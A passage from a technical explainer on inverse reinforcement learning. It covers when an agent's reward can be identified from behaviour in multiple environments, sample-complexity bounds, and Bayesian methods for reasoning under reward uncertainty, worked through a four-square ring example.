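If the machine can't choose the tasks, it may never learn the reward. If the same task repeats forever, for example, the machine can copy the first demonstration perfectly and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the machine falls short of the person's best behaviour by more than ε. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a many-dimensional oval) containing all the rewards still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. After each mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour,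 which rules out about half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

### Two environments and a soft-optimal agent

With a soft-optimal agent, two environments are often enough. Potential shaping depends on the environment's transition probabilities and discount factor, so a change to the reward stays hidden in both environments only if it is a shaping in both. This means that there must be two functions, v and w, such that

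v(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = w(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w(s′), for every state s and action a.

Constant functions always solve these equations, and they correspond to adding a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if there are no other solutions. They prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward, one in each environment, then determines that reward up to a constant. With n states and k actions, there are n × k equations and 2n unknowns, so the condition holds if the effects of actions on the next state are varied enough.

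Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place the tables I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action. They stack the results for all actions into one table. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of this table, its number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. The test doesn't use the agents' behaviour, so an observer can run it before collecting any data.

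The ring has four squares, so the required rank is 7. The next table gives the result for several possible second environments, assuming the reward may depend on both the square and the chosen step.

| Second environment | Rank | Numbers left free in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| One step in ten goes the wrong way | 6 | 2 |
| The agent discounts by 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| Every step fails half the time and the agent stays where it is | 6 | 2 |
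| Only clockwise steps fail half the time | 7 | 1 |

Only the last one determines everything except the constant. Anticlockwise steps work the same way in both rings, so the equations for those steps force v and w to be equal. The equations for clockwise steps then require v to be equal on neighbouring squares, and therefore on all four.

When only the discount factor differs, the test becomes simpler. A less patient agent gives the same weight to immediate rewards and less to later ones, which helps the observer separate the two. Rolland and colleagues show that comparing the two agents identifies the reward up to a constant under exactly the condition that would let the observer infer a state-only reward from one soft-optimal agent. The four-square ring fails that condition, as the previous section showed.

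In simulations, Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. A pair of 100-square grids that differed only in how often moves failed to go as intended also passed, and so did a single grid with two different discount factors.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

Three of the second environments in the table leave the same two constants free, one on the odd squares and one on the even squares. In all three, the agent's choices don't affect whether its next square is odd or even. Economists call a variable like this exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its current one. Common examples are the weather, customer demand and movements in the stock market.

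Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, which the agent can't influence, the reward can't be identified from any number of environments, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable's probabilities differ between environments and it affects everything else in the state. Adding a bonus to the reward whenever the variable has a particular value doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't make that value occur more often. Each value the variable can take adds another free parameter. For example, an observer could watch farmers in a hundred climates and learn how rain changes what they do, but still not know how much they enjoy a sunny day for its own sake.

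The result holds only if the agent cannot control the variable in any environment the observer uses. Letting the ring agent stand still gives it control of the variable, which is why that change could reveal the bonus on the even squares.

### Transfer without full identification

An observer who wants to predict behaviour in a particular third environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with behaviour in the first two environments gives the right policy in the third if and only if observing the agent there would rule out none of those rewards. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

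The original ring and the slippery ring together pass this test when the third ring has any other rate of slipping. The two numbers they leave free, one for odd squares and one for even, don't affect behaviour in any ring where the agent has to move every turn. The pair fails the test if clockwise steps in the third ring fail only some of the time.

Rolland and colleagues found the same pattern in larger examples. In one, a 400-state grid, a random wind pushes the agent an extra step. The wind is exogenous, so the reward stayed unidentified however many agents they watched. But after they had watched four agents, each in a different wind pattern, observing more agents ruled out no more rewards, and the inferred reward gave the right policy under new wind patterns. Another example was a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two environments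 with different volatility gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, the observer could predict the firm's investment in a third environment with much higher volatility.

A similar result covers changes in patience, or the discount factor. Suppose the transition table for one action commutes with those for all the others, meaning that taking the two actions in either order gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. Then observing behaviour under two discount factors is enough to predict it under any third. The ring meets this condition because a clockwise step followed by an anticlockwise one ends on the same square as the reverse. An observer who sees the ring agent act under two discount factors can therefore predict its behaviour under any other, but still can't identify its reward.

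### When two environments are too similar

These tests assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the observer only has estimates, the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the policies don't cause large errors in the reward.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a severe example of this problem. There are two states and two actions, and the agent gets reward 1 in one of the states. In the first environment, its actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action in one state changes the next-state probabilities by β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But if β is small, the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment,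 where the agent has real control over the next state, a policy trained on this reversed reward loses about 4.8 in long-run value.

If β is 0.01, the agent takes the decisive action 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 percent under its opposite. An observer would need more than 100,000 choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart with 95 percent reliability.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of degree. The shapings of each environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane in three dimensions. They measure the angles between the two subspaces, excluding the constants, which both always contain. If an angle is small, some changes to the reward are a shaping in one environment and nearly a shaping in the other. If the angles are large enough and the inferred reward explains both agents' behaviour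 well enough, a policy trained on that reward is close to optimal under any transition probabilities.

They also prove a weaker guarantee for a single environment, which covers small changes to its transition probabilities. In the slippery ring, for example, the reward with v = 0 gives slightly wrong probabilities, but an agent that acted on them would lose only about 0.02 of a long-run value near 10.

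*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses similar ideas to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. Its algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that is most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour in at least one available environment. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

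### Who can get a second environment

Some observers can change the environment easily. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics lab, which can vary the weight or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator, which can vary the road conditions. In both cases, having a skilled person demonstrate the task again is the expensive part. Amin and Singh mention psychologists, who can rebuild a mouse's maze.

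Other agents are part of an agent's environment and can change it by changing their own behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a wildlife patrol that wants to know what poachers are after. They prove that in some games, observing responses to one fixed strategy isn't enough to choose a good strategy reliably, even with unlimited data. The patrol can get the missing information by varying its routes.

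Economists usually have to wait for the environment to change. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent as its circumstances change, which happens often in economics and finance. This works if the agent adapts to the new conditions and its reward stays the same. A researcher could also compare groups in different environments, such as physicians in two hospitals with different rules, but only if both groups have the same reward. The researcher can partly check whether the reward is the same, because often no single reward explains two policies that come from different rewards.

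Some observers have no second environment. Researchers who study Denmark's car tax, for instance, can't lower it, and owners in a country with lower taxes may want different things from a car.

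## How much the observer can learn from few trajectories

An observer who can't change the environment can still collect more data from it. So far the observer has known every action probability exactly. With a finite log, they have to estimate those probabilities, and every error in the estimates becomes an error in the inferred reward.

### One difference in the ring

Take the soft-optimal ring agent again. The observer knows the ring and the temperature, and takes the reward to depend only on the square. Everything the log reveals about r₃ − r₁, which is really 1, comes from the agent's choices on squares 2 and 4. If the log contains n steps from those squares, and k of them go to square 3, the estimate is

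log(k/(n − k))/0.9.

The fraction k/(n − k) is the observed odds of stepping to square 3. With 14 of 20 steps to square 3 the estimate is 0.94, and with 15 it is 1.22, so a single step moves it by 0.28. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the truth, is approximately

1/(0.9 × √(n p(1 − p))),

where p is the true probability of stepping to square 3, here 0.71. Because of the square root, the observer needs a hundred times as many steps to make the error ten times smaller.

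| Steps from squares 2 and 4 | Length of the log in turns | Standard error | 95% interval around the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.55 | −0.07 to 2.07 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.17 | 0.66 to 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.055 | 0.89 to 1.11 |

The log is twice as long as the number of useful steps because the agent spends every other turn on square 1 or 3. After 20 useful steps the interval still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out that the agent is indifferent between squares 1 and 3. In about 4 percent of such logs, the agent steps to square 1 at least as often as to square 3, and the estimate is zero or negative. The observer needs about 2,300 useful steps to get within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence.

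The estimates are this precise only because a state-only reward lets the observer pool squares that offer the same choice. If the reward may also depend on the step, the observer must estimate the log-odds for each square separately. A 40-turn log contains about 14 steps from square 3 but only 6 from square 1. The standard error of the log-odds on square 1 is then about 0.83, compared with 0.45 if the observer can pool squares 1 and 3.

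### When the agent never makes the other choice

If the reward on square 3 is 5 instead of 1, the agent steps from an even square to square 3 with probability 0.989. The chance that it does so 20 times out of 20 is about 0.80. In all of those logs, n − k is zero and the estimate is infinite. When the true difference is 1, this happens in only about one log in 900.

Statisticians sometimes avoid infinite estimates by adding a small number to each count. If the observer adds 0.5 to both counts, the estimate becomes 4.1, and if they add 1, it becomes 3.4. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number added.

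A log like this still limits how weak the preference could be. If the true difference were 2, the agent would step to square 3 every time in about 5 percent of 20-step logs. If it were 5, this would happen in 80 percent, and if it were 10, in 99.8 percent. The observer can therefore be fairly confident that the difference is at least 2, but has no grounds for an upper limit. A health economist faces the same problem if every physician in the records orders the same test for chest pain. The physicians evidently value the test, but the records don't show how much it would have to cost before they stopped ordering it. An upper limit has to come from outside the data, for example from a prior distribution over rewards.

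The estimate improves slowly as the log gets longer. After 200 steps from the even squares, there is still an 11 percent chance that the agent has never stepped to square 1. Even when the log is long enough to make the estimate finite, the observer needs about 19 times as many steps to reach a given standard error as when the true difference is 1. This is because the reward depends on the logarithm of each action's probability. Overestimating a probability by 0.01 changes its logarithm by 0.02 if the true probability is 0.50, but by 0.65 if it is 0.011.

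### States the agent rarely visits

If the agent doesn't start on square 1 and the log shows no step to it, the observer has no data on what the agent would do from there. This does little harm in the ring, because square 3 offers the same two moves. In a larger environment, the places an agent avoids may be the only ones where certain choices come up.

Additional trajectories are less informative if they all start in the same state, because few of them may reach later decisions. Suppose a hospital's records all begin at admission, and at each stage one patient in ten goes on to the next line of treatment. A thousand records then contain a thousand first decisions, about a hundred second decisions and about ten third decisions. Even if the patients are independent of one another, the observer has only those ten or so observations of third-line treatment, and their number depends partly on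 the physicians' earlier choices.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a limit on the risk of missing a state altogether. Suppose the agent can visit n states, and each trajectory reaches any given one of them with probability at least q. The chance that N independent trajectories miss at least one state is then at most

n(1 − q)ᴺ.

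In the ring with a difference of 5, a ten-step trajectory from square 2 reaches square 1 with probability 0.054, and the other squares far more often. According to the formula, 80 trajectories are enough to bring the risk of missing a square below 5 percent, while an exact calculation gives 55. Those 55 trajectories contain 550 steps but, on average, only about three visits to square 1.

With an optimal agent, which never goes from square 2 to square 1, more trajectories don't help at all. But if the observer can put the agent on any square and see what it does, a single look at each state reveals the policy of a perfectly rational expert, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that in some problems, any reliable method has to query the expert at least as many times as there are states.

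### What the published bounds count

Researchers have also worked out how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the environment. An upper bound gives a number of samples that is enough for a particular method, while a lower bound gives a number below which no method can succeed on every problem. The published bounds are hard to compare because they differ in what the observer samples, already knows and has to find.

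Several of them reverse the situation in the ring, so that the observer knows the agent's policy and has to learn about the environment. For example, a hospital might publish its treatment protocol while nobody outside the hospital knows how often each treatment works.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this situation for an optimal agent and rewards that depend only on the state. The observer estimates the transition probabilities from sampled trajectories, and succeeds by finding any one reward that makes the known policy optimal in the true environment. With n states and k actions, a number of samples on the order of

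n² log(nk)/β²

is enough. Here β measures how clearly the policy can beat its alternatives. Some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 must satisfy every one of Ng and Russell's inequalities with at least β to spare. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities change the coefficients of those inequalities. As long as no coefficient is off by more than β/2, the reward that Komanduru and Honorio's method returns also works in the true environment.

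If β is zero, no finite number of samples is enough. An example is the ring agent that always steps clockwise from squares 1 and 3, whose policy is optimal only if squares 2 and 4 have exactly equal long-run values. If steps sometimes slip and the observer has to estimate how often, a reward that makes the two values equal under the estimated slip rates will almost never make them equal under the true rates.

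The order n² also omits a factor of 1/α from the full formula, where α is the smallest chance of reaching any given state in one step from the starting state. These chances can't add up to more than 1, so α is at most 1/n, and the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Komanduru and Honorio derive a minimum number of samples that an observer needs. They construct a family of environments with two actions. The agent's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action's probabilities differ slightly, in a way that requires a different reward in each environment. The observer sees one trajectory, which is equally likely to start in any state. If the trajectory is shorter than on the order of n log n steps, where n is the number of states, the observer picks the wrong member of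 the family at least half the time.

The upper bound of n² log(nk) and the lower bound of n log n are further apart than they look, because the first holds β fixed, while in the second β shrinks as the number of states grows. With β written out, the lower bound is log n/(n²β²), and the upper bound is at least n⁴ times as large. In simulations with seven states, seven actions and β of about 0.0032, the lower bound is about 4,000 samples and the upper bound about 19 million, ignoring constant factors. All five methods that Komanduru and Honorio tested succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound.

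Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the observer a harder goal, which is to learn the whole consistent set. The observer again knows an optimal agent's policy, but can now try any action in any state at any time, as in a simulator. Each task lasts H steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The observer succeeds if every reward in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and the other way round. A close match differs by at most ε in every state, for every action and at every step. If the observer may fail with probability δ, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

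H³nk(log(1/δ) + n)/ε².

Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

The two terms in the brackets come from two kinds of difficult environment. In the first, every action but one leads to either of two final states with equal chance. The remaining action reaches the first state slightly more often, and the observer has to find that action. In the second, each alternative to the agent's action makes half of the next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the observer has to find out which states are in which half. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the number of states, which is why the number of states enters the formula a second time.

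Metelli and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails if the observer restricts the reward to depend only on the state. Suppose one action leads to states A and B with equal probability, and another leads to A slightly more than half the time and to B otherwise. If the agent chooses the second action, A must be at least as good as B. If that action's true probability of leading to A is slightly below one half, B must be at least as good as A. A tiny error in estimating one probability can therefore greatly change the set of rewards that explain the agent's behaviour. Without the restriction, the set changes only a little, because the observer can also explain the agent's choice by a small reward for the action itself.

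Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, consider data that an observer is more likely to have. Their observer knows neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. In the simplest case, the observer has recorded episodes of H steps in which the optimal agent was acting. Ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of H³n²/ε² episodes are enough to recover the rule that generates all the consistent rewards. Recovery succeeds if each reward has nearly the right long-run values, averaged over the states the agent visits.

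In another case, someone else's behaviour produced the episodes and the agent only indicates what it would have done in each state. The number of episodes needed then rises to the order of H⁴n²C/ε². C measures how poorly the recorded visits cover the states and actions on which the observer wants to evaluate the rewards, and is infinite if the recorded behaviour could never produce one of them. The observer also needs more data if an optimal agent has several equally good actions and rarely uses one of them. If the agent uses that action one time in a thousand, the observer needs on the order of a thousand visits to the state to discover that the action is optimal too.

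An observer who can question the agent while exploring the environment needs on the order of H⁴n²k/ε² episodes, but the guarantee then covers the states that any policy would visit.

| Bound | What the observer samples | What they already know | What counts as success | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper | Transitions along trajectories | An optimal policy | One reward that makes the policy optimal | n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough |
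| Komanduru and Honorio, lower | A trajectory with a random start | An optimal policy, two actions | One reward that makes the policy optimal | At least n log n steps |
| Metelli and colleagues | Any action in any state, at will | An optimal policy | The whole set, within ε everywhere | At least H³nk(log(1/δ) + n)/ε² samples |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | The agent's own episodes | Neither policy nor transitions | The whole set, on average over visited states | H³n²/ε² episodes are enough |
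| Zhao and colleagues, online | Episodes the observer steers, with the agent's advice | Neither policy nor transitions | The same, for the states any policy visits | H⁴n²k/ε² episodes are enough |

The offline case comes closest to an observer who watches an agent in one environment. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but this depends on their measure of success, which averages the observer's error over states. When the data are the agent's own episodes, a state the agent never visits has no weight in that average, so the observer can be completely wrong about it and still succeed. Metelli and colleagues give such states full weight, and they acknowledge that an observer who has only trajectories cannot meet this standard, because some states may be almost unreachable.

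### Why one log may need far less

These bounds have to hold for the hardest environment of a given size, and most environments are easier. The ring is an extreme example. Suppose an optimal agent always steps to square 3 from the even squares and to square 2 from the odd ones, which gives β = 0.5. For an environment with four states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and this β, Komanduru and Honorio's full formula gives about 900 million samples for a 5 percent chance of failure, even with the most favourable α. In the ring, eight samples are enough, one for each step from each square, because steps never fail and the estimated transition probabilities are then exactly right.

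Much of the gap comes from the discount factor. The formula contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴ because an error in one transition probability can affect the value of every later step. Raising γ from 0.1, the value used in Komanduru and Honorio's simulations, to 0.9 multiplies the bound by more than 6,000.

Constant factors matter too, even when an upper and a lower bound grow at the same rate. For an environment with 100 states, 4 actions, tasks of 20 steps and unchanging transition probabilities, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Metelli and colleagues' lower bound is about 700,000 samples, while they prove that about 155 billion are enough. Neither number would help an observer much in planning a study. Metelli and colleagues list bounds that adapt to the problem at hand as an open question.

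An observer who already has data can sometimes check the result with a test from Komanduru and Honorio that doesn't require knowing β. Their method returns the smallest reward that satisfies every estimated inequality by at least 1. If the absolute values of that reward add up to much less than the inverse of the estimation error, the reward is very likely to be right for the true environment as well. The size of the reward reflects how clear-cut the particular problem is, which a worst-case bound can't do.

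### Newer results for soft-optimal agents

The ring's standard error also depends on how often this agent makes each choice. Recent work extends this kind of calculation to soft-optimal agents in general.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward. Some of these quantities are the same for every consistent reward. One is the difference in long-run reward between two policies with the same start, because potential shaping adds the same amount to both. The observer can calculate this difference by using the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities as if it were the reward.

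Consider two policies in the ring that both start on square 2. From the even squares, the first always steps to square 3 and the second always steps to square 1. Under the true reward, the first earns 1 on every second turn and the second earns nothing, so their discounted returns differ by 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74. The logs of the probabilities 0.71 and 0.29 differ by 0.9, which gives the same answer. After 200 steps from the even squares, the standard error is 0.82, so an interval around the true difference runs from about 3.1 to 6.3.

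These intervals become accurate as the number of trajectories grows. The proofs assume that every action probability stays above some fixed minimum and that the data cover every state. The ring agent with a difference of 5 meets both conditions, because its rarest choice has a probability of about 0.011. But that choice is usually missing from a 20-step log, so the estimate is still infinite.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for finite samples instead. Their data are a single long trajectory, whose steps are not independent. The observer first estimates the policy, then picks one reward consistent with it by a least-squares rule that gives more weight to more frequent states and actions. The guarantees bound the distance between this estimate of the reward and the reward the rule would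 pick if the observer knew the policy exactly. Belomestny and colleagues state that the rule selects one of the consistent rewards and doesn't rule out the others.

The observer can also keep all the rewards that the data could support. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, take the equations that define the consistent set of a soft-optimal agent and loosen them to allow for errors in the estimated policy. The observer then searches the enlarged set for a reward with a simple structure, such as one that rarely changes over time. For rewards that are linear in features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The squared standard error in the ring shrinks at the same rate with the number of steps.

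### What more data cannot settle

None of these results makes the consistent set smaller, however well the observer estimates it. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 5, 1, 5) lead to the same policy in the original ring, so any log is equally likely under both, whether it covers 40 turns or 4 million.

For a helper who must choose where the agent starts, this ambiguity soon outweighs the sampling error. Suppose the observer assumes that squares 1, 2 and 4 have equal rewards. After 2,000 steps from the even squares, they can estimate the 0.71 advantage of starting on square 3 rather than square 2 with a standard error of about 0.04. If they assume instead that squares 2 and 4 are worth 5 more than square 1, the same log gives an estimate near −1.92, with the same standard error. The gap between these estimates is about 70 times the standard error, and a longer log would increase that ratio.

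## Keeping a range of rewards instead of one estimate

A cautious observer can report all the rewards that fit the data, or say how probable each one is, instead of choosing between 0.71 and −1.92 as the advantage of starting on square 3.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every possible reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treat the agent's actions as evidence that updates the observer's prior beliefs about the reward.

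The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards expressing their beliefs before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between fixed limits for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a normal prior or a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero. If a few states are likely to be goals, they suggest a prior with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones.

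The observer also needs a likelihood, the probability that an agent with reward r would have produced the log. For a soft-optimal agent, this is the product of its action probabilities over all the recorded steps:

P(log | r) = π_r(a₁ | s₁) × π_r(a₂ | s₂) × …

Ramachandran and Amir actually use the Boltzmann-rational formula, but in the ring the two formulas give identical probabilities. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, which expresses what the observer should believe after seeing the log:

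P(r | log) is proportional to P(log | r) × P(r).

To turn this product into probabilities, the observer would have to add it up over every possible reward, which is rarely practical. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws a sample of rewards from the posterior instead. It starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. The total cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the algorithm visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited rewards serve as the sample.

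Most of the computing time goes into the likelihood, because the algorithm must compute how an agent would behave under each proposed reward. PolicyWalk stores the current optimal policy and revises it only when a change in the reward makes another action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler called ValueWalk and compares it with PolicyWalk on control tasks. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends Bayesian IRL to problems with more dimensions than earlier work handled.

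Ramachandran and Amir also prove that if the agent is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's rule for picking one reward from the consistent set returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The rule's penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

### The ring with a prior

Suppose the observer gives each of the four rewards in the ring an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference r₃ − r₁ then has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The sum r₁ + r₃ has the same prior and is independent of the difference.

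Now the observer sees 20 steps from the even squares, and they give an estimate of 1 for r₃ − r₁, with the standard error of 0.55 found earlier. If the error is roughly normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

(1/0.55²) / (1/0.55² + 1/2) ≈ 0.87.

The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(1/0.55² + 1/2) ≈ 0.51. The prior pulls the estimate slightly towards zero and makes it slightly more precise.

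The next table shows three quantities as the log grows. We assume that the agent also takes as many steps from the odd squares, half of them in each direction. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Quantity | Prior | 20 useful steps | 2,000 useful steps | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₃ − r₁ | 0 (1.41) | 0.87 (0.51) | 1.00 (0.055) | 1 (0) |
| r₁ + r₃ | 0 (1.41) | 0 (1.41) | 0 (1.41) | 0 (1.41) |
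| Probability that r₃ exceeds r₂ | 50% | 66% | 69% | 69% |

The posterior for r₁ + r₃ always equals its prior, because the agent's steps depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The same goes for r₂ + r₄. With unlimited data, the observer knows that r₃ − r₁ is 1 and that r₂ equals r₄, but r₃ − r₂ still has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The observer can therefore be only about 69 percent sure that the agent prefers square 3 to square 2.

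Even this 69 percent comes from the prior. The observer expected squares 1 and 3 both to be near zero, so when it learns that square 3 is better, it concludes that square 3 is probably above zero and square 1 probably below. If the prior standard deviation for each reward were 0.5, the figure would be 84 percent, and if the standard deviation were 2, it would be 60 percent. An observer who expected the even squares to be worth 1 more on average would be 69 percent sure that the agent prefers square 2.

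The prior also affects estimates of quantities that the data can determine, but its influence on them fades as the data accumulate. If the reward on square 3 is 5 and the agent steps there 20 times out of 20, the ordinary estimate is infinite. The standard normal prior gives r₃ − r₁ a posterior mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8, with only about a 1 percent chance that the difference is 5 or more. If each reward instead has a prior standard deviation of 5, the posterior mean is about 8. Observers starting from these two priors would both approach 5 if they watched for long enough. Watching longer would not reduce a disagreement about r₁ + r₃, because the data cannot determine that sum.

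An observer can check how much the result depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with a different prior and a longer log. If changing the prior matters less as the log grows, more data can resolve the uncertainty about the reward. Otherwise, the observer needs either a different kind of evidence or a good reason for the prior.

### How much worse a policy could be

Someone who plans to act on an inferred reward usually cares less about the reward itself than about how much performance they could lose if it is wrong. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to bound this loss. In their example, a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, people would want to know how much worse its policy could be than the best possible one, judged by the demonstrator's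 unknown reward.

Brown and Niekum draw a sample of rewards from the posterior. For each one, they calculate the loss of the policy being evaluated, which is the long-run value of the best policy under that reward minus that of the evaluated policy. They then sort the losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, known in finance as the value at risk. They go slightly further up the list to allow for the limited sample size. With 1,000 sampled rewards, they take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. They also require the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1, because otherwise multiplying the reward by ten would multiply the loss by ten.

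They tested the bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight types of terrain, each with its own unknown reward. Moves went in the intended direction 70 percent of the time. An optimal agent provided demonstrations of 100 steps each, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned a policy from them. The table shows how far, on average, this bound and an older one that Syed and Schapire published in 2008 exceeded the policy's true loss.

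| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the loss | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile of the loss | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, given the limit on the weights and the discount factor of 0.9, so the older bound is uninformative even with nine demonstrations. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that Brown and Niekum get from one. But the older bound makes weaker assumptions because it needs no prior. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and drew the true rewards at random from the permitted range. Their 98 percent figure therefore applies to cases where the prior suits the problem, and they left the effect of other priors to future work.

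The bound also depends on how reliable the observer assumes the demonstrator is. Brown and Niekum repeated the test with a demonstrator who took a random action 20 percent of the time. When they assumed the demonstrator was nearly perfect, the bound was often below the true loss, because the method treated mistakes as evidence of preferences. The bound held in most trials when they assumed less reliability.

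In a driving simulator, the bound correctly ranked three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. The first policy avoided other cars but preferred the right-hand lane, the second changed lanes at random without regard to traffic, and the third tried to hit other cars. Their bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively. A bound based on the worst possible reward ranked the safe policy last. That bound assumes the agent cares only about whichever feature differs most between the policy and the demonstration. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, so the safe policy's preference for one lane counted for more than the other policies' collisions.

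The bound shrinks partly because all these policies ran in the environment where the demonstrations took place. In the original ring, the same moves are optimal under every reward consistent with a soft-optimal agent, so the loss bound falls to zero as the log grows. In the ring where standing still is possible, a robot acting for the agent on the average reward from the posterior above would go to square 3 and stay there. If square 2 is actually better, the robot would lose 9 × (r₂ − r₃) from then on. Even with unlimited data from the original ring, there is a 5 percent chance that this loss is above 10.3.

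### Deciding by the average or by the worst case

Once the observer has a range of rewards, they still have to decide what to do. Suppose the agent is about to start on square 2 of the original ring, and the helper can move it to square 3. The helper has unlimited data and the standard normal prior. The gain from moving the agent is

V(3) − V(2) ≈ 0.71 − 0.53 × (r₂ − r₁).

It's positive if the even squares are worth up to about 1.35 more than square 1, and negative beyond that. The next table gives the helper's choice under four rules. Two of them need a limit on the rewards, so for those two we assume that every reward lies between −1 and 1.

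| Rule | Result for the agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Moving gains 0.45 on average | Move |
| Best average over the worst 5 percent | Moving loses 0.64 | Leave |
| Best worst case, compared with leaving the agent | Moving loses up to 0.34 | Leave |
| Smallest possible regret | Up to 0.34 if moved, up to 1.24 if left | Move |

Deciding by the average is the easiest rule to compute. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward. A policy's long-run value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so averaging its values over many rewards gives the same result as computing its value under the average reward. In this example the average reward is (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The helper needs only this reward to decide, but can't tell from it that moving the agent has about a one in five chance of making the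 agent worse off.

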